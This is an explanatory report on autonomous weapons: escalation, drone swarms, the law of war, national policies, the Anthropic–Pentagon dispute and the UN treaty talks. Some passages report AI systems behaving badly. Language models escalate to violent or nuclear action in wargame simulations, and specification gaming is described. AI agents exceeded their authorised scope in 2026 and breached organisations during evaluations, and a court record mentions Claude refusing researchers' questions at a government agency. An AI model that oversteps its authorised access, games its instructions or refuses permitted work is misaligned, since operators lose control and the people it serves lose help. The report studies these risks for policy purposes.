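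Autonomous weapons could also make a war harder to end. Commanders can order soldiers and drone pilots to stop firing, but they can't recall a drone that has no radio link. If it attacks an hour after a truce begins, the other side may see the attack as a deliberate breach. A short limit on operating time would mostly solve this for drones, but not for weapons that wait for weeks, as mines do.

The evidence that machine speed causes escalation is still weak, because it consists mainly of one exploratory wargame and an analogy with financial markets. The war in Ukraine is a poor test because both armies are already fighting, so one more mistaken attack changes little. The danger of escalation is greatest in a crisis between countries that are still at peace.

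### Could a small group attack thousands of chosen people?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because nobody has to steer each one. *Slaughterbots*, a short film he helped release in 2017, shows swarms of palm-sized drones that use facial recognition to hunt down politicians and students.

Parts of this scenario already exist. Ukraine makes drones by the million and can reportedly launch hundreds of Hornets to search an area for vehicles. At $600 each, the price of the guided drone in the earlier example, 10,000 drones would cost $6 million, which a government and some armed groups could afford. Software is even easier to spread, because open-source vision models are free and anyone who recovers an intact drone with an unencrypted computer can copy its detector.

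There is no good public evidence, however, of a fielded weapon that can pick out chosen people in large numbers. The only detailed claim that a swarm hunted people is Kokhanovskyy's account of ten drones near Chasiv Yar, and those drones reportedly attacked anything in a given area. Recognising a face requires a fairly close and clear view, and one developer said the small drones in Ukraine had trouble recognising even military targets at 500 metres. A person's politics or religion usually isn't visible, so an attacker would need photographs of the victims and some idea of where they were. Walls and closed doors would also protect many of them.

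Mistakes would be common too. Suppose an attacker had photographs of 1,000 people in a city of one million, and the software wrongly matched one in every 1,000 other residents. If the drones scanned everyone, they would mark about 999 people who weren't on the list. These errors would stop an army that wanted to obey the law from using the drones, but they might not deter an attacker who wanted to terrorise the city.

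An indiscriminate attack on a crowded place would require much simpler software than the selective killing in the film, and is a more immediate danger. Armed groups already use drones, and the Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought ones in Iraq about a decade ago. Autonomy would let such a group attack with more drones than it has pilots, and jamming the control link would no longer stop the drones. The group would still have to obtain explosives and prepare many weapons without anyone noticing.

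A repressive government has fewer obstacles. It holds identity photographs, controls the territory and doesn't need to hide its preparations.

Large armed forces are likely to make the technology cheaper for everyone. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI that take advantage of large numbers of weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he expected a shift to swarms of autonomous drones "over the next several decades". There is strong evidence that the components are spreading, but Russell's full scenario remains a forecast.

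### When the system has a goal of its own

If an AI system more general than an image detector commanded weapons, it could interpret every image correctly and still do something its operators never intended. Suppose they told it to stop all shelling from a district within an hour. It might attack an ammunition depot in a neighbouring country, because nobody had told it that avoiding a wider war mattered more. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies its instructions in a way that violates the intention behind them. Better training images might stop a detector from labelling an ambulance as an army truck, but they would not prevent specification gaming.

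No armed force is publicly known to have given a general AI system this kind of command, so the evidence comes mainly from simulations with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Lamparth and colleagues had three such models, all now old, play the Taiwan Strait game. In some runs, the briefing included the president's priorities, in order: protecting American personnel, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not.

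*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models made decisions for simulated countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models. The 2026 paper adds that no current method can verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision of this kind.

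Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put more recent models into simulated nuclear crises. In open-ended scenarios, GPT-5.2 tended to hold back and repeatedly lost to opponents that escalated more readily. Training models to win such games might therefore train them to escalate.

AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's simulations, but *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) questions whether the models are the cause. League and Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

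League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could make any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out. If they are right that the objective matters most, restraint in a test without a fixed goal would be little reassurance, because a commander would normally give the system a goal.

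Restraint can also be dangerous. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which an AI-led American team tried to minimise confrontation, and the team playing China attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups. The China team backed down against a human-led team that seemed readier to fight. Americans played the Chinese side, so the result may reflect how Americans expect China to behave more than how it would behave.

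AI agents also exceeded their authorised scope outside simulations in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations. These incidents are at most indirect evidence about the drones now in use, because the agents could plan and write code, while a drone's detector only marks objects in images. The incidents are more relevant to future systems that might direct many drones at once.

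Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a single physical weapon out of human control would resemble an industrial accident more than a catastrophe, because it would soon run out of fuel or ammunition. The argument applies less well to a system that commands thousands of drones, with crews who keep refuelling and rearming them because they believe the orders are genuine. Even a brief attack could start a war if the targeted country believed that people had ordered it.

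## What does the law require, and what are states negotiating?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. States in the CCW talks affirmed this in 11 guiding principles in 2019, and also affirmed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, according to SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. These rules bind the people who plan and order attacks, so a commander who launches a drone that finds its own targets has the same duties as one who orders an artillery barrage. But some of these duties involve checking the target shortly before the strike, and by then there may be nobody who can see it.

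### A drone hunting tanks and a drone hunting fighters

Suppose a commander has a drone with learned targeting and no radio link after launch. The drone could spend ten minutes searching two square kilometres of open steppe for tanks, or an afternoon searching a town for fighters.

Distinction is much easier on the steppe than in the town. An enemy tank is a military objective by nature, so if the detector is reliable and no friendly tanks are nearby, recognising the tank answers most of the legal question. In the town, a person's appearance is very little help in deciding whether they may be attacked, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

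Under the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the text doesn't specify how much doubt. Britain declared when it joined that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. A confidence threshold can't replace that assessment. Even if a well-calibrated detector gave a man a score of 0.95 for "person with a rifle", the chance that he was a lawful target could be far lower.

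The Protocol also forbids attacks with weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective. In the earlier example of a town with 100 combatants, the detector flagged about two noncombatants for every combatant. A commander who knew this and let a weapon attack everyone the detector flagged could hardly claim to be directing it at combatants. The same weapon could be lawful in a place that civilians had left.

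Software can help estimate the civilian harm in a proportionality assessment. For example, the drone could break off if it detects anyone on foot within 50 metres of a tank. It can't detect people inside a house, which matters far more in the town than on the steppe. The military advantage depends on the battle plan. Destroying a tank that blocks a bridge may justify more risk than destroying one that is waiting for repairs, but the drone can't distinguish between them. The commander therefore has to set a limit on civilian risk that would be acceptable even for the least valuable target the drone might attack.

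The duty to take precautions includes cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has no communications link, so the commander has to be confident before launch that nothing important will change before it strikes. A commander could plausibly be that confident for ten minutes on an empty steppe, but not for an afternoon in a town. The duty also covers the choice of weapon. If a cable-guided drone could reach the target, its pilot could look before striking, so a commander would need a good reason to send a drone without a link instead.

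An attacker may not target people who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, unless they fight on or try to escape. A detector that registers only a tank could miss its crew climbing out with their hands up. But armies already lawfully attack tanks from distances at which the crew has little chance to surrender. The commander can reasonably treat the risk of hitting a surrendering crew as small unless the enemy unit has begun to give up. In the town, the drone would encounter wounded and surrendering people individually and would have to recognise each one.

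| Rule | What a detector could do | What the commander must judge before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Recognise tanks and protective emblems | Whether everything there that looks like a target is a lawful one |
| Proportionality | Count visible people near the target | How much the target is worth, and who may be out of sight |
| Precautions | Break off if a listed warning sign appears | Whether the situation could change, and whether another weapon would be safer |
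| Protection of people who surrender | Recognise raised hands in some cases | Whether enemy troops are likely to surrender |

A careful commander with good test results could probably send the drone onto the steppe lawfully, but it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully send it into the town with a detector like those whose performance is public.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". China, Russia, Ukraine and South Korea are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but the United States has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since 1974.

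The reviewers are usually government lawyers. They check whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military objective. They can answer most of these questions about a rifle from its design. With learned targeting, the answers also depend on the training images and on where soldiers use the weapon, so the reviewers need the target profile and the error rates for each setting. They can approve a weapon with conditions. They might approve the drone in the example for use against tanks in open country but not against people in towns.

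The Protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear when retraining a detector calls for another review. A sensible rule would be to repeat the review whenever retraining adds a class of target or a kind of terrain. But a crew that loads a different detector onto its drones at the front may not realise that it has changed the weapon in a legally important way.

Secrecy is a bigger weakness, because states do not have to publish their reviews, and only a minority have said publicly that they have a regular procedure. The reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon. An Article 36 review could stop a bad weapon in a country with independent-minded lawyers and good test data, but outsiders usually can't tell whether one has.

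### National policies

The American directive on autonomy in weapons permits autonomous weapons under conditions and does not require a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The memorandum also requires an annual review, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The rules may well become looser. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier Pentagon order, which requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints.

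The Pentagon wrote the directive's safeguards and can change them, but Congress requires it to report any change to the directive within 30 days. The Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. As of April, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service.

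China says it would support a binding treaty "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French research institute, calls this calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. In 2022 China gave the CCW group a list of features that make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. Two of the features are that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be unacceptable, China's proposal would ban hardly any weapons now in use.

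Russia and Israel argue that existing law is sufficient. In 2018 they opposed any work towards a treaty, along with the United States, South Korea and Australia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018). These states also wanted to discuss the possible benefits of autonomous weapons.

South Korea seems to have moved towards the middle since then. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain and others in proposing draft articles based on existing law, and in 2024 it hosted a summit on military AI. It did not vote against the UN resolution of October 2026.

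Ukraine was among the states that supported or could accept a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian. Yet it has tested drones that choose their own targets in Crimea and does not plan to regulate military AI at home. These positions are compatible, because a country under attack may want a ban that would also bind Russia and still develop the weapons until there is one. Ukraine also gives up little by supporting a treaty while Russia opposes it.

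### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how this happened. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, because the company could not block a particular use or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

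Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones.

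The department's answer was mainly about who decides how it uses Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree and said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. In court, the government argued that the restrictions made it unclear how it could use Claude and risked disabling military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

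Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court could therefore rule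 for the Pentagon without finding that Anthropic was hostile.

The judges in Washington found the Pentagon's worry about unreliable service reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin gave the refusals less weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

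The designation upheld in Washington remains in force and the California one is blocked, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

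Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Anthropic says it couldn't, which is plausible because other learned systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, but the claim rests on the company's own assessment of its models. The Pentagon also has a reasonable concern, since an army can't depend on software that might refuse a task during a battle. That is a good reason to buy a different product, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

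The case has little direct relevance to the drones now in use, which run small detectors. As of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute matters more for future systems that might direct many weapons at once. It also shows that a supplier's terms are a weak safeguard, because the buyer can go to a company that doesn't insist on them.

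### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to target people directly. Since 2021 it has recommended allowing the rest only against military objectives by nature, in small areas, for short times, and where no civilians are present, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off.

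The drone that hunts fighters in the town would be illegal under this proposal. So would a border gun that automatically fired at anyone in the Demilitarized Zone, even if everyone there were an attacker. The drone that hunts tanks could be legal if its behaviour were predictable, but its lack of a radio link would be a problem because nobody could supervise the drone. Phalanx would probably remain legal at sea, since it shoots at missiles and its crew can stop it.

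The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would forbid an accurate drone from attacking soldiers in a trench line that civilians left months ago, even though it might kill fewer bystanders than artillery. But the rule is simple, and it protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom detectors are particularly likely to misclassify. It would not cover a drone that targets trucks, even though the drone also kills their drivers.

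The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. Nobody can predict every output of a learned detector, so the ban would forbid all learned targeting if read strictly and almost nothing if read loosely. States would need to agree on a test, such as how often trained commanders correctly predict what the weapon will attack.

The proposal follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which bans some weapons and regulates the others. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states support this approach.

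### The vote in New York and the talks in Geneva

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work in September 2026. Its final report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text. The final version leaves out ethics and the design and development of weapons. It also leaves out requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC had welcomed in an earlier version. For learned targeting, the loss of these requirements is probably the most serious, because they would have given states a reason to demand test results from one another.

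By then 76 states supported treaty negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55 percent). On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026), and China abstained.

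In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch. That resolution only set up informal consultations. Support stayed almost as wide in the October vote, when the text called for negotiations, though the totals are not strictly comparable because the October vote was in committee, before the vote in the full Assembly. Neither resolution can oblige states to agree to a treaty.

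The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Before it began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. More than 100 states favoured a treaty, according to LB.ua. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, relaying Reuters. In October the United States had instead offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of the three could block the proposal.

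As a compromise, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president said some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The expert group will develop the instrument over two years and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

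The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, called it a "watered-down mandate". The mandate does give states a deadline and a document to write. But states that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also object to a binding text in 2028. A binding CCW treaty by then looks unlikely unless the United States and Russia change their positions.

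Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, in a forum where no single state has a veto. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after the CCW had agreed only to restrict them. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and both Koreas never joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the CCW adopts, but many of the states that build these weapons would probably not join.

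### Is existing law enough?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it already forbids the worst uses, such as using a weapon with an unreliable detector to target people in a town. General rules also remain usable as technology changes. The duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians applies to any weapon, whereas it is already unclear whether the CCW group's 2026 definition covers Brimstone, a missil​e that has been in service for about two decades. A new treaty could also put the countries that obey it at a disadvantage against those that don't.

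Supporters of a treaty can accept that existing law forbids these uses and still argue that it leaves too much to each government's judgment. The law sets no maximum search area, flight time or error rate, and states assess their own weapons in secret. Two armies could study the same drone and disagree in good faith about whether it is safe enough to use near a village. A treaty with a ten-minute limit on flight time, or a ban on targeting people, would leave much less room for disagreement. If the United States joined, the treaty would also give the phrase "any lawful use" in American contracts a stricter meaning.

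In 1995 CCW states set a precedent for acting early when they banned laser weapons that blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But armies could do without blinding lasers far more easily than Ukraine or Russia could now do without drones that resist jamming. The armies that most need restraining are therefore very unlikely to accept a general ban on autonomous weapons. The case for narrow limits on targets, places and times is stronger, because they would make existing law more precise and would still allow weapons that shoot down missiles. An instrument that merely required states to obey existing law would add very little.

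### Checking what the software does

A ban on possessing autonomous weapons would be extremely hard to verify. Inspectors can count nuclear missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a Super aEgis II whether its owner requires an operator's approval before it fires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. Inspectors who read the code would learn military secrets, and the next software update could make their findings obsolete.

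Rules about use are easier to check because attacks leave evidence. Investigators who recover a drone's computer, as in Zaporizhzhia, may be able to read the list of objects its detector recognises. If the list includes "person", they would have reason to suspect a breach of a ban on targeting people. But the software might use that class to avoid people, so investigators would also need the engagement rule.

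A treaty could require armies to keep every version of a model, with the settings for each mission, and to show them to investigators after a suspicious attack. An army could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each file before the mission so that investigators could detect later changes. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and an edited file would produce a different code. It would not reveal how the weapon works. It also would not prove that the drone ran that file, but investigators could check this if they recovered the drone's computer intact.

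Several bans in the law of war, including the one on blinding lasers, have no inspectors. States mostly obey them because they fear retaliation, prosecution or disgrace, or because they don't need the weapon. The difficulty of verification is therefore a much stronger objection to a ban on possession than to limits on use. Even under limits on use, a state that feared invasion would probably keep the software for unrestricted attacks ready to install.
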